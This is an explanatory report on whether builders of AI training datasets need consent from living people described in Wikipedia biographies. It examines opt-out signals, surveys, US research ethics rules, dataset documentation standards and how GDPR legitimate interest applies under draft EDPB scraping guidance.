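| Prime minister | None, though they chose a public career | Granted by the editors | Controls signals on an official website, but not on Wikipedia |
| Footballer | None, though he may have given interviews as a player | Granted by the editors | Has no say in either |
| Crime victim | None | Granted by the editors | Has no say, even over the newspaper sites that named her |
| Actor's child | None, and a parent would have to give it | Granted by the editors | Has no say in either |
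| Pseudonymous editor | None, though they chose to write in public | Granted by this editor for their own text | Has no direct control over either |

### Who sets the signals

In *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025), Lee, Hong and colleagues examined permissions in DataComp CommonPool, the collection of 12.8 billion captioned images that also contained passports and CVs. They searched captions, the words visible in images and the information stored in image files for copyright notices. In a subset of 47.7 million English samples that they could still download, 1.22 million had notices, or about 2.6%. This suggests around 122 million in the whole collection. The three searches found largely different images, so a builder who checked only captions would have missed most of the notices. In a separate random sample of 955 images, 106 had watermarks.

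They also read the terms of the 50 web domains that supplied the most images. About 60% of the images from those domains came from sites whose terms prohibited scraping. Of the images from sites whose robots.txt files mentioned OpenAI's crawler, 93% came from sites that barred it completely. But of the images from sites with a general rule for unnamed crawlers, only 3.9% came from sites that barred those crawlers. Someone who downloads CommonPool with an ordinary program can therefore often collect images from sites that have tried to keep AI companies out.

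Lee and colleagues warn that an openly released dataset can mislead its users into thinking the builder has already dealt with consent. They recommend a single system in which data owners opt in. For practical reasons, they treat whoever put an image on a web page as its owner, so little can be learned from their figures about what the people in the pictures wanted. The high-school student whose news photograph ended up in the collection could not have barred crawlers from the page, although the newspaper could have.

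EU copyright law generally permits automated analysis of lawfully accessible text unless the copyright holder has objected in a machine-readable way, but even the site owner may not have chosen whether to object. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) checked 3,445,751 websites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026. The share of sites carrying such an objection to AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Default settings chosen by web platforms and hosting companies accounted for 15% to 78% of these objections, depending on the country.

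Most of the Czech objections came from one company, the online-shop platform Shoptet. In archived copies of 25 of its shops, a line disallowing AI training appeared on 23 between August and September 2026, apparently in a single update. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech objection rate would have been 0.84%. Objections that were on by default appeared on 60% to 95% of a platform's sites, while those that owners had to switch on appeared on at most 2.1%.

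Lawenda calls this "delegated consent", since the platform decides for its users unless they change the setting. The same platforms also decide for their users when they include no objection, which leaves the users' sites open to AI crawlers. The study did not look at Wikipedia or check whether crawlers obeyed the signals. It still casts doubt on treating a website's setting as its owner's considered view, and the people described on the site are even further removed from the decision.

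### What people say when asked

In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) surveyed 76 AI academics and industry professionals and 212 members of the public. They asked whether companies should be able to train models on publicly available data "without explicit informed consent". The public opposed this by 90% to 4%, and practitioners by 64% to 31%.

These people are not representative of the population. The researchers recruited them in 2025 through university mailing lists, social media, industry contacts and a website where people swap survey responses, and most lived in Europe. The gap between the two groups is wide enough that it probably reflects a real difference, but the exact percentages are not very reliable.

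The survey also had no question about people like the footballer. Loakman and Lin discuss the answers as views on the consent of copyright holders, although the question did not specify whose consent it meant. Its examples were social media posts, PDFs and YouTube videos, which suggest creators. Someone who objects to a company profiting from an artist's videos may not mind a university using four sentences about a retired player. Still, the answers are evidence against the assumption that people regard anything public as free to use for training.

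The 90% and the 2.1% of site owners who switch on an objection come from different people answering different questions, so the two figures need not conflict. Some owners may want AI search tools to find their sites, and others may not know that the setting exists.

### The case for asking

The argument from control is that people should have a say in what others do with information about them. The EDPB includes this among the interests at stake when someone publishes data for one purpose and a company scrapes it for another without the person's knowledge. King and Meinhardt point out in *Rethinking Privacy in the AI Era* (2024) that most privacy law assumes people know who is collecting their data, and that this assumption fails for scraped training data. People then have to find out where their data has gone and ask for its deletion. They want companies to ask people before collecting their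 data.

Asking for consent also matters for dignity. Edward Bloustein's view of privacy implies that copying an account of someone's life into a database is an affront even when no harm follows. If so, their agreement removes the affront. This agreement matters most for the victim. A researcher who used the account of the crime with her agreement would be treating her as a person with a view about it.

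The third argument is that training is a new purpose, which neither the newspaper that named the victim nor Wikipedia's editors had in mind. Only the dataset's builder decides to use the text this way, and the builder wants the text and bears none of the harm.

The argument from control is the weakest of these when it concerns facts that other people witnessed. Thousands of spectators saw the footballer play, and it is hard to see why he should be able to stop them, or anyone else, from recording the score. His claim to control is stronger for his date of birth and present job, which have little to do with football.

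### The case against

Biographers generally have not needed their subjects' permission. An unauthorised biography can contain accurate information the subject would have suppressed, and public figures rarely succeed in stopping one. Brazil was an exception until 2015, when its Supreme Court ended the requirement for permission. The singer Roberto Carlos had gone to court there and got a publisher to withdraw a biography of him in 2007.

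The freedom to write biographies without permission rests largely on the public's interest in learning about the subject. A defender of datasets can argue that this freedom surely extends to copying a biography, but a builder who uses the footballer's article to train masking software has no particular interest in him, and any similar article would do. On the other hand, historians have long compiled facts about hundreds of people from biographical dictionaries to study a profession or a class, and nobody thinks they should have asked each living member for permission first. The freedom is also narrower for private people. Writing about a celebrity's unknown spouse without permission may count as an invasion of privacy, so the freedom to write biographies does little to justify using the names of the victim and the child.

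A consent rule would also give powerful people a veto. The prime minister could refuse, or agree only if the builder left out a scandal. Models would then learn about politicians from text the politicians preferred. This is a very strong objection to requiring consent from office-holders, but a weak one to requiring it from the other four people, who have no comparable power to protect.

Whether asking for consent is practical depends on the size of the dataset. Suppose a builder needs ten minutes to find and contact each person. Contacting a million people would take about 167,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for 100 people. For the 553 biographies that Papadopoulou and colleagues had annotated by hand, it would take 92 hours. The EDPB considers consent rarely workable for large-scale scraping, but a team that can have five people annotate a few hundred biographies can probably also write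 to the living subjects.

Asking everyone for consent would create its own privacy risk. Encyclopedia articles seldom include contact details, so the dataset's builder would first have to compile addresses for a million people, and that list would be more dangerous than the biographies.

The remaining objection to asking for consent is that it would leave gaps in the record. Lawenda cites research showing that consent to share digital traces is selective, so it determines who appears in the data. For example, if a corpus had 10,000 biographies, 2,000 of them about women, and 30% of the women and 40% of the men agreed to take part, the new corpus would have 600 women and 3,200 men. The women's share would fall from 20% to under 16%. These consent rates are invented, but a model trained on such a corpus would learn from a record even more lopsided than Wikipedia's.

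Refusal might not help the person who refuses either. If the footballer's article is the most accurate source about him, a model trained without it may have only older copies and forum gossip to learn from. This objection matters much less for masking tools, which need varied biographies but not a complete record of any one person.

### Notice, opting out and a line at public figures

Builders who cannot ask everyone for consent could still tell people. Under the EDPB draft, a builder may skip notifying people individually if that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, considering the number of people, the age of the data and the safeguards, but must then publish the information. In one of the draft's examples, a developer collects up to 20 years of posts that contain no direct identifiers, and a public notice is enough. In another, a developer collects recent discussions among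 5,000 people whose names and email addresses are in the data, and must inform each of them.

Wikipedia biographies fall between these examples because they name people but rarely include contact details. The draft recommends a searchable list of the pages scraped, which is easy to produce for an encyclopedia. The footballer could find his article by searching for his name, but the victim and the child would find nothing, because neither has an article under their own name. A notice on a developer's website also reaches only people who already suspect they are in the data.

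Notice becomes more useful if people can then refuse. The law firm Reed Smith reads the draft as calling for a way to opt out before collection begins. King and Meinhardt object that opting out leaves the work to individuals, few of whom will do it. The low use of optional settings in Lawenda's study supports this. King and Meinhardt contrast opting out with Apple's iPhone software, which asks people when they first open an app whether it may track them elsewhere. By one estimate, about 70% refuse. People may feel differently about advertising than about biographies, but the default matters a great deal.

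Builders could lighten this burden by treating changes to the live encyclopedia as objections. Before each release, they could compare their copy with Wikipedia, drop any article that editors have deleted, and remove any birth date that editors have shortened to a year. The footballer would then have to make his request only once, to Wikipedia. Researchers who need a fixed test set could publish a list of withdrawn entries and leave those out of new scores.

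Another compromise is to require consent only from people who are not public figures. This prevents a prime minister from vetoing the use of an article and follows a distinction that biographers already make. But it is hard to classify someone like a former footballer who was a public figure only as a player, 30 years ago. If a dataset includes a few hundred such people, its builder should ask each of them, but for hundreds of thousands, a searchable notice and an easy way to opt out are a reasonable substitute, provided that the dataset leaves out details such as exact dates of birth.

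The same rule works badly for the people it is most meant to protect. Leaving out the names of the victim and the child is better than asking for their consent. A dataset builder would have to trace the victim and write to her about the crime, which could distress her, and the child cannot answer.

The pseudonymous editor is the easiest of the five to ask, because every Wikipedia account has a talk page where a researcher can request permission without learning the editor's legal name.

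## What research ethics rules and dataset standards ask

US research ethics rules depend on whether a study involves contact with people or private information, and a corpus of encyclopedia text seldom involves either. A researcher at an American university who sends a Wikipedia editor questions for a study normally has to get approval from an ethics board, or at least establish that the project is exempt, but one who downloads ten years of that editor's posts usually does not. Codes written for internet research start from what people expect and how the work could harm them. Dataset standards call for builders to document what they did.

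### The Common Rule

The Common Rule is the main set of US regulations on research with people. Institutions apply it through review boards of at least five members, including one non-scientist and one person from outside the institution.

Under the *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), published by the US Department of Health and Human Services, a living person becomes a "human subject" if a researcher gets information by intervening or interacting with them, or obtains, studies or generates "identifiable private information" about them. Private information includes behaviour in a setting where people can reasonably expect that nobody is observing or recording. It also includes facts that someone gave for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect will not be made public, such as those in a medical record.

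By this definition, the prime minister, the footballer and the pseudonymous editor are probably not human subjects of a biography corpus. The researchers who build it don't interact with them, and they cannot expect a published article or a public edit to stay private. The crime victim is a harder case. If she gave her name to the police and a court then withheld it, she gave it for one purpose and had good reason to think it would not become public. It isn't obvious that a newspaper could change this by printing her name.

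The rule requires neither consent nor review for research that re-uses identifiable private information if the information is publicly available. This exemption applies to cases like hers and also covers research involving children, so the actor's child gets no extra protection.

The government gives its reasoning in one sentence of the *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), the Federal Register notice of the revised rule. For publicly available information, it says, "IRB review would not reduce the risk" (an IRB is an institutional review board). That sentence doesn't address how large the risk is, but elsewhere in the notice the government accepts that harms from the disclosure of information "can be significant".

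The reasoning fits the examples in the notice, such as research in the archives of a public library, because a historian who reads a file there changes little for the people in it. The reasoning fits a dataset builder less well, because the builder publishes the data. A board that had looked at WikiBio before its release could have asked why the dataset needed a "children" field, and removing that field would have reduced the risk.

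Under one exemption, researchers may use private records if they record the data without identifiers and do not contact or re-identify the people. These conditions do not apply to public data. One commenter on the draft rule wanted to extend the ban on re-identification to public datasets, and another wanted to ban publishing anything that would lead to re-identification. The government adopted neither suggestion. Many commenters also objected to researchers deciding for themselves whether their work was exempt, but the final rule does not specify who must decide.

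The exemption may not protect a researcher who works out the legal name behind an editor's username. The definition of a human subject covers private information that a researcher "generates", and the link between the two names was not public before. Federal agencies must also consult re-identification experts and reconsider what counts as identifiable at least every four years. AI agents can identify a forum user for a few dollars, which is a good reason to reconsider it.

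Biography, journalism and history do not count as research under the rule, as long as the work focuses directly on the individuals it describes. An editor who writes the footballer's article therefore needs no approval. A dataset builder who wants 700,000 introductions can hardly rely on the same provision, because that work does not focus directly on him.

Even without the exemption, a review board could let many biography projects go ahead without consent. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), a board can waive consent if the research poses no more than minimal risk, the waiver does not harm the subjects' rights and welfare, and the research would be impracticable without it. Minimal risk means that the probability and severity of harm are no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life. The most natural reading of this definition considers each person's risk separately,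 so a one-in-10,000 chance of harm could pass even when a dataset imposes that chance on a million people.

### How the rule applies online

In 2013 a committee that advises HHS on research protections issued non-binding advice on how an earlier version of the rule applied to the internet. The committee counted posts on open wikis as public behaviour, and concluded that research on publicly available datasets needs no review, whether or not they contain identifiers. It advised that information people intentionally put online should count as public unless the law or the site's policies indicate otherwise. That reasoning covers the editor who writes an article but not the footballer it describes, who posted nothing.

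The committee added two cautions that dataset builders tend to leave out. The first is that researchers should consider the norms people express in an online space, even if those norms do not bind the researchers. For Wikipedia, the obvious example is the editors' policy on living people. The second is that the duty to do good and avoid harm might justify more care than the regulations require, for instance if someone wrongly believed that only a small group could see a post.

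The rule counts information as identifiable only if a researcher can "readily" identify the person, but no official text defined "readily". The committee could not settle how easy identification must be, and it doubted that counting the clicks needed to reach a name would work.

### Expectations and harm

Defenders of the American approach usually make a comparison like the Harvard sociologists' one to a public square. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internet Research Ethics* objects that the line between public and private is much less clear online, and that visibility does not necessarily mean consent.

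Zimmer, Vitak and colleagues (2025) write in *AoIR Ethics in Action* that data gathered from websites and platforms often falls outside a narrow definition of human subjects. University boards may therefore never see the work, and researchers decide largely on their own how to collect, store and publish the data. The Association of Internet Researchers (AoIR), a scholarly society, has tried to fill this gap with guidelines since 2002. The most recent version is *Internet Research: Ethical Guidelines 3.0*, from 2019, according to a notice for a discussion of the guidelines' history (AoIR, 2026). Michael Zimmer, who had criticised the release of the Harvard students' Facebook data, was one of its four authors.

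The AoIR guidelines have no category of exempt data. They give researchers questions to answer at each stage of a project, from design and collection to analysis, publication and storage. Public availability is one consideration, along with what people in that setting expect, how vulnerable they are and what could happen to them if strangers traced the material to them. The 2012 version states the principle that the more vulnerable the person, the greater the researcher's duty to protect them. The 2019 version acknowledges that researchers can't ask millions of people for consent. It suggests asking later, and only those whom the researcher wants to quote or single out in a publication.

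For a biography corpus, that would mean training on the footballer's article without asking him, but writing to him before printing the four sentences about him as the paper's example. An easy way to avoid the problem is to choose someone long dead. Lebret and colleagues explained WikiBio with the article on Frederick Parker-Rhodes, a scientist who died in 1987.

The Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, approaches privacy and consent through the harm that research can cause. It was written for computer security research, in which someone studying a network of hijacked machines can harm thousands of owners without meeting any of them. It keeps the three principles of the Belmont Report, the 1979 document behind the Common Rule: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. It adds respect for law and the public interest, and extends respect for persons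 to people whom the research affects but does not target.

That extension closely fits the victim and the child. They are not the subjects of the biographies, so a builder who asks only whether the subjects are public figures never considers them. Under the Menlo approach, the builder first lists everyone the work could affect and then looks for harm to each.

Both codes leave a lot to the researcher's judgement, so two careful people could reach different answers about the same corpus. They also depend on researchers knowing and using them. Zimmer and colleagues surveyed internet and communication researchers in late 2023 and early 2024, and the 225 responses pointed to possible gaps in training. In December 2024 the US government asked whether it should write national guidelines for research on such data. It received fifty responses, and one recurring difficulty was how to respect people's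 autonomy when a dataset is too large to ask everyone in it for consent. In October 2025 it was still uncertain whether any guidelines would follow.

### A datasheet for a biography corpus

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2021) adapts an idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet describing its properties and limits. The builder of a dataset answers questions about why it exists, what it contains, how the data was collected and who will maintain it. Several questions apply only to data about people.

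The answers below are for a hypothetical corpus. A university team has taken the introductions of 50,000 English-language biographies of living people from one encyclopedia dump to train software that masks names.

| What the datasheet asks | A model answer |
|---|---|
| Can anyone identify individuals? | Yes. Every text names its subject. Software removed the names of people who have no article of their own, but a hand check of 500 texts found nine that it had missed, so about 900 probably remain. |
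| Is any of the data sensitive? | Yes. Some texts mention religion, ethnic origin, political party, illness or a criminal record. The team left out former names and family fields. |
| Did the data come from the people themselves? | No. Volunteer editors wrote the texts, mostly from published sources. |
| Did an ethics board review the work? | The university's board classed it as exempt because the text is public. The board did not assess the dataset. |
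| Did the team notify the people? | Not individually. A public page lets anyone search the list of articles by name. |
| Did they consent? | No. The editors licensed their copyright, and the people described agreed to nothing. |
| Can they withdraw? | Yes, although they never consented. Anyone can ask for removal without giving a reason, and the team deletes the text within 30 days. It cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. |
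| Has the team analysed the effect on them? | Yes. It expects most of the risk to fall on people with short articles, and has cut all dates of birth to the year. |
| Will the dataset change? | Twice a year the team drops articles that Wikipedia's editors have deleted. It lists withdrawn entries by number, because a list of names would draw attention to the people who wanted to leave. |
| What should nobody use it for? | Finding, contacting or profiling the people in it. |

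"No" is an acceptable answer to the datasheet's question about consent. The datasheet is meant to make dataset builders reflect and to tell users what they are getting, and it has no passing score. A plain "no" tells later users more than a statement that the data is public, which is easy to mistake for permission.

The form's question about withdrawal applies only if the builder obtained consent, so a builder who asked nobody can skip it. Builders should answer it regardless, because people who were never asked most need a way to withdraw. A builder could also easily read the questions about "individuals" as covering only biography subjects, although the family fields and the 900 missed names belong to other people.

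### Conference checklists

Most dataset builders in AI research face a shorter version of these questions when they submit a paper. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has required a checklist since 2021. The early version asked whether authors had discussed consent from the people whose data they were using, and whether the data contained personally identifiable information. The 2025 guidance on new datasets asks about consent from people whose "asset" was used. For a Wikipedia corpus, this points to the editors, who gave permission through their licence, rather than the footballer, who is described in the text but doesn't own it.

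The conference's separate code of ethics is more relevant. Under it, authors who build a dataset from real data about real people should get explicit consent or explain why they could not. That is easy to explain for a million biographies but would be harder for a few hundred.

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main society for research on language technology, uses a checklist with questions about whether authors checked their data for information that names or uniquely identifies people, and what they did to protect it. These questions clearly apply to a biography corpus. The question about consent comes later, in a part on human annotators and participants that authors can skip if their study had none. Researchers who download two million biographies without using annotators or participants can therefore skip the consent question.

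Both checklists allow authors to answer "no" or "not applicable" with a reason, so "the data is public" is usually enough. A conference probably could not require consent outright, because that would rule out nearly all research on web text.

### Ethics statements in biography papers

The ethics statement in Charpentier and Lison's work on restoring masked details is only two short paragraphs long. In the first, they acknowledge that attackers could use the system to unmask private documents, but argue that people who mask documents could use it first to find weak spots. This is a reasonable defence of the research, and it addresses the most serious danger.

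In the second paragraph, which is one sentence, Charpentier and Lison state that their three datasets consist of "either publicly available data" or synthetic documents. The public data was Wikipedia biographies and court rulings, and the synthetic documents were notes on invented patients. The sentence does not distinguish the invented patients, who have no privacy to lose, from the footballer and the applicants in human rights cases, who do. In three more sentences, Charpentier and Lison could have stated that most of the biographies' living subjects do not know about such uses, that the system's training text named them, and whether anyone could ask to be left out.

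The 2023 multilingual corpus has much fuller documentation. Devinney and colleagues provide a data statement with entries on why they built the corpus, its languages, who wrote the texts and in what setting, and the columns in the file. They report a 2010 survey in which about 87% of Wikipedia's contributors were men. The data statement has no entry on consent, notice or removal.

The omission is probably due in part to the format. Data statements, which Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed in 2018, are meant to show whose language a dataset represents, so they describe its writers and annotators. This works well for most text datasets, which have no particular subject. But a biography corpus is also about people who didn't write it, and the format doesn't cover them.

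In their ethics section, Devinney and colleagues consider the people described, mainly as groups. They warn that the corpus reproduces stereotypes, such as the association of women with home and family, and that non-binary people are largely missing. They also note that the corpus's information about living people may already be out of date, and advise users to run the published code on a recent dump. This safeguards people whose articles editors have since deleted, which few other biography papers do.

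They end the statement by acknowledging that they are collecting "other people's words and labour". The words and labour are the editors', and the statement does not acknowledge the people whose lives the text describes.

A datasheet would highlight one of the limits that Devinney and colleagues report for their corpus. Their filter accepts the category "mountaineering deaths", which includes articles about accidents as well as biographies. They found such articles extremely uncommon and left them in. The articles hardly matter for a study of language, but they may name survivors and relatives who have no biography of their own.

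The length of a statement is a poor guide to how well a study protects people. The short statement in *Wiki-Talkie* is debatable, but removing the editors' names protected them more than a longer statement would have.

### Wider rules for AI

The EU's AI Act is the only instrument here that requires developers to publish information about their training text. Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU must publish a summary of the content they trained on, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The template covers public datasets, licensed data, scraped websites, data from users and synthetic data. For scraped text, a company lists the largest sources by domain name, generally the top 10%. It also describes how it respected copyright holders' objections and removed illegal content. The template has no question about whether the people described in the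 text consented to its use.

The summary would show the footballer at most that a company had used Wikipedia, and he would have to work out for himself that this included him. A company that crawled Wikipedia would almost certainly have to list its domain. If it used a dump, the template requires it to name the dataset only if the dataset makes up more than 3% of the public datasets used for that type of content. English Wikipedia's five billion words would be 0.5% of a trillion words of public datasets, so a general description would be enough.

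In July 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a profile of generative AI risks to accompany its general AI risk management framework. NIST recognises that training on personal data strains accepted privacy principles, including transparency, consent and stating the purpose of data collection. It also notes that most developers do not disclose their sources, so people cannot tell whether their details were used. The suggested actions include checking training data for privacy risks and monitoring what models reveal. The option to withdraw consent is listed among the actions for evaluations with human subjects, which again leaves out people who appear only in the text.

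The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted principles on AI in 2019 and updated them in 2024. They call for respect for privacy and data protection throughout an AI system's life, and for plain information about data sources where this is feasible and useful, but they have no specific rule on public web text. The OECD's older privacy guidelines, from 1980, go further. Under them, organisations should collect personal data by lawful and fair means and "where appropriate, with the knowledge or consent" of the person. This wording lets a dataset builder give notice instead of seeking consent, and "where appropriate" leaves room to do neither.

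### Wikimedia's own assessment

The Wikimedia Foundation published a human rights assessment of AI in 2025. The assessors looked at the Foundation's own AI tools, the effect of generative AI on its projects, and outside developers who train models on its content. For outside training, they listed privacy among the risks, along with bias, inaccuracy and cultural sensitivity. They described these as potential harms to monitor and did not find that any had occurred.

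Under the free licence, the Foundation alone can do little about outside training. It has more influence over large companies that pay for its commercial data service, which reports deletions as well as new edits. A contract could require those customers to act on the deletions.

The Foundation's staff have worked separately on the privacy of editors. Zimmer and colleagues summarise a paper by three staff members on research and privacy on Wikipedia. The paper covers re-identification, anonymity and what the community expects of researchers, and it proposes good practice for both editors and researchers. The summary does not mention biography subjects.

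### Who has to comply

| Instrument | Who must follow it | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Common Rule | Institutions whose research a participating US agency conducts, funds or regulates | A board can stop the research, and the agency can end its support |
| AoIR guidelines and Menlo Report | Nobody, unless a university or funder adopts them | Criticism from other researchers |
| Datasheets | Nobody, unless a journal, conference or employer requires one | Usually nothing |
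| NeurIPS and ACL checklists | Authors who submit papers there | Rejection without review |
| AI Act training summary | Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| NIST profile | Nobody, unless a contract includes it | Nothing |
| OECD principles | No company or researcher; governments that adopt them make a political commitment | Pressure from other governments |
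| Wikimedia's assessment | Nobody; it contains recommendations to the Foundation | Nothing |

Which rules are binding depends on who funds the work, where the builder publishes it and whether a model reaches the European market. A company that funds its own biography corpus and publishes it online without a paper or a model falls outside all of them. Copying their details affects the footballer, the victim and the child in the same way whether a university or that company does it, and only data protection law applies to the copying itself.

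## European law: using biographies without consent

A company that funds its own biography dataset can avoid research codes and conference checklists, but it must follow the GDPR if it is based in the EU. The GDPR also applies to companies elsewhere if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour. Because the law covers public personal information as well as private, a dataset builder needs one of six legal grounds before copying a footballer's encyclopedia article.

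Consent is one of six legal bases for processing personal data under the GDPR. The others apply when an organisation needs the data for a contract with the person, a legal duty, the protection of someone's life, a public task, or a legitimate interest. A footballer whose biography is in a dataset has no contract with its builder, no law requires anyone to build the dataset, and building it isn't necessary to protect anyone's life. A public university can sometimes treat its research as a public task. Without consent, most private builders are therefore left with legitimate interest.

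Dataset builders avoid relying on consent partly because so many people would have to answer. Another reason is that, according to the EDPB's guidance on consent, an organisation that chooses this legal ground cannot switch to another when consent fails. If a builder wrote to 500,000 people, and 10,000 agreed, 20,000 refused and the rest never replied, it could use only the 10,000 biographies of those who agreed.

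### How legitimate interest works

The builder has to meet three conditions, which appear in the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) on this legal ground:

1. The builder, or somebody else, is pursuing a legitimate interest.
2. The builder needs personal data to pursue it.
3. The interests and rights of the people in the data do not outweigh it.

An interest is legitimate if it is lawful, clearly stated and real at the time. A tool that drafts short biographies from a list of facts is specific enough, but "future AI products" would be too vague. The EDPB has accepted that developing a chatbot to assist users may qualify. If a developer has not decided how people will use a general model, the board recommends in its draft guidelines on web scraping that the developer state the model's purpose, including whether it is commercial, public or scientific.

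Necessity is harder to show. If a less intrusive method would work just as well, the builder cannot rely on this ground, however small the harm. If no such method exists, the next step is the balancing test, which weighs the interest against the effect on people and what they could reasonably expect.

The builder must do all this in writing before copying anything. The EDPB adopted the final guidelines on 10 November 2026, after two years of consultation and revision. Under them, a builder need not treat legitimate interest as a last resort, but should not choose it automatically because it looks less demanding than consent.

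### What the scraping draft covers

The guidance closest to AI training is still a draft. The EDPB adopted Guidelines 03/2026 on 7 July 2026 and closed the consultation on 30 October, and its consultation page showed no final version in mid-November. IAPP's *Web scraping for generative AI is subject to the GDPR* (2026), a commentary from the privacy profession's main association, predicts small but possibly important changes rather than a new structure. EPIC, an American privacy group, has asked the board to "go further".

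The draft covers only private organisations and generative AI, so it doesn't directly apply to a public university or to software that only masks names. It also leaves out organisations that scrape data and hold it for others without intending to train a model themselves, which describes quite a few dataset builders. Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board's Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026) notes that the draft does cover a developer who acquires a ready-made dataset. A developer who downloads a biography corpus is therefore covered, but the builder who published it may not be.

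The GDPR applies to the copying whatever the method, so a builder would gain little by arguing that downloading a Wikipedia dump is not scraping because the Wikimedia Foundation offers the file for download. A regulator asked about a dump would probably reason much as it would about scraping.

### Half a million living people

Suppose a company in France wants to train a model that drafts biographies, and takes 500,000 articles about living people from a recent Wikipedia dump. Of these people, 50,000 are politicians, celebrities and others who still have a public role, 449,000 are less well known, like the footballer, and 1,000 are under 18. If one article in ten also names somebody without their own article, such as a relative or a crime victim, the corpus includes another 50,000 people mentioned in passing. These numbers are invented.

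The company meets the first condition because its aim is lawful and specific. The second is harder to meet. English Wikipedia probably also has about a million biographies of people who have died, and if the company only wants the model to learn how a biography is written, it should explain why those articles aren't enough. It could reasonably answer that a model trained only on them would learn about few recent occupations and institutions, and would write about everyone in the past tense. But the company might need only 100,000 biographies of living people to correct this, not 500,000.

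The GDPR does not protect the dead, but its preamble allows member states to make their own rules, and Denmark applies data protection law for ten years after a death. Articles about dead people can still contain personal data about living people. If the actor had died, the line about the child would still be about a living person. A missing date of death is weak evidence either way, so a builder should presume, as Wikipedia's editors do, that anyone born in the past 115 years is alive.

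The company has no good justification for using the names of the 50,000 people mentioned in passing. A model can learn to write that an actor "has two children" without learning the children's names. Using these names therefore fails the necessity condition, so there is no need to weigh the company's interest against the child's. Exact birth dates fail it too, because a model can learn where a date goes in a sentence as well from an invented date as from a real one. The EDPB recommends replacing some of the real data with synthetic data where feasible.

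The company then applies the balancing test to the remaining data. The draft lists factors to consider but does not weight them, so the last column here is a judgement.

| Factor in the draft | In this corpus | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of source | An encyclopedia that anyone can read without an account | The company |
| Who made the data public | Volunteer editors, mostly from newspapers and books | The person |
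| Restrictions on the site | A free licence and official downloads | The company, but weakly |
| Relationship with the person | None | The person |
| Who the person is | Prominent, obscure or under 18 | Depends on the person |
| Kind of data | Mostly careers, with some illnesses, crimes and family matters | Depends on the article |
| Method of collection | A large collection, but by defined criteria | Neither clearly |
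| Consequences | The company cannot easily delete anyone from a trained model | The person |

In the draft, a website's restrictions matter because they affect what people expect. For example, someone who uploads their data to a platform that permits scraping and tells its users so can expect it, unlike someone who uses a platform that forbids it. The footballer did not upload anything or choose Wikipedia over a stricter site, so Wikipedia's open licence and downloads are very weak evidence of what he expects.

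The EDPB worries most about indiscriminate crawling, in which a developer scarcely knows what it has collected. National Law Review's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) praises the board for admitting that this can happen. The company in France chose every article because it describes a living person. It has therefore avoided the worst fault of a general crawl, but it can hardly claim not to know what is in the file.

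The balance clearly favours the company for the prime minister, because people have good reason to ask about the prime minister's career. Children's interests clearly outweigh the company's, because the sentence of the GDPR that creates this ground singles children out for protection, and the company could leave out all 1,000 of them and lose only 0.2% of its articles. A young tennis champion may be an exception, but a company that keeps one should be able to explain why.

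The footballer's case is close. His data is mundane, the chance of harm is small, and an encyclopedia is a respectable source. But he did not publish any of the data, does not know it is being used, and gets nothing from its use. The company probably wins if it takes real precautions and probably should not win if it takes none. Since 449,000 of the 500,000 people are in his position, whether the corpus is lawful depends largely on those precautions.

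### Which safeguards count

A company can add safeguards and weigh the interests again if the balance goes against it. The EDPB does not want companies to get credit for things the law already requires. A privacy notice on the company's website is compulsory, so it does not count as an extra safeguard. Removing unnecessary details is also compulsory, yet the draft oddly lists leaving out certain categories of data as an extra safeguard. The board explains that this both satisfies the law and reduces the effect on people. The distinction between compulsory measures and extra safeguards will be hard to apply if the final text keeps it.

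Some measures clearly go beyond the minimum. The company could let people opt out before it collects anything, without asking for a reason. It could remove duplicate passages, since repetition makes memorisation more likely, and test the finished model for personal details. The draft also suggests leaving out publications that could expose particular people to abuse or physical harm. For this corpus, that would mean dropping articles about crimes against living victims, even if the victim's name has already been removed.

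Pseudonymous editors need a different safeguard, which is for the company to take the articles without their edit histories. The EDPB is concerned that people will censor themselves if they think a model connected to web search could identify them. An editor who writes about the prime minister has reason to worry about being identified.

### Two examples that nearly fit

Of the draft's seven worked examples, Example 7 is the most encouraging for someone building a biography corpus. In it, an organisation develops a text model using only free and public sources, respects copyright holders' objections, limits memorisation, makes it easier for people to exercise their rights and names its sources. The EDPB thinks the balancing test "may generally be considered as met" in that case.

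The company in France could do nearly all of this. But the example also requires that the people concerned have "manifestly made the content public". The prime minister has done that with speeches and election leaflets, but not with an article that strangers wrote. The footballer has not done it at all. Example 7 describes a case that passes, so a corpus that differs from it in one respect may still pass, but the company can't rely on the example alone to show that.

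Example 2 concerns old posts without direct identifiers, for which a public notice is enough. One of the developer's additional safeguards is to exclude pages that directly identify people. This would remove every Wikipedia biography, because each one has the person's name at the top.

Both examples seem to be about social media, where people post about themselves, possibly under pseudonyms. A biography is written by someone else and uses the person's real name. In Example 6, an organisation collects public voice recordings for a voice generator and adds no protection against misuse, and the EDPB says it cannot rely on legitimate interest. Biographies are less dangerous than recordings that could be used to clone a voice, but a builder who puts names, birth dates and family details online without safeguards is closer to Example 6 than to Example 7.

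### Telling people, and letting them object

An organisation that gets someone's personal data from another source must normally tell that person within a month who it is, what it is doing with the data and why, which legal ground it relies on, where the data came from and what rights the person has. It does not have to do this if it is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

Writing to 500,000 people at ten minutes each would take 50 people about a year, which is a strong reason to allow the exception. The age of the data also counts, but that doesn't help a company using a recent dump. The EDPB adds that organisations should not routinely use the exception unless they are working on archives, research or statistics, so a commercial developer has a weaker case than a university.

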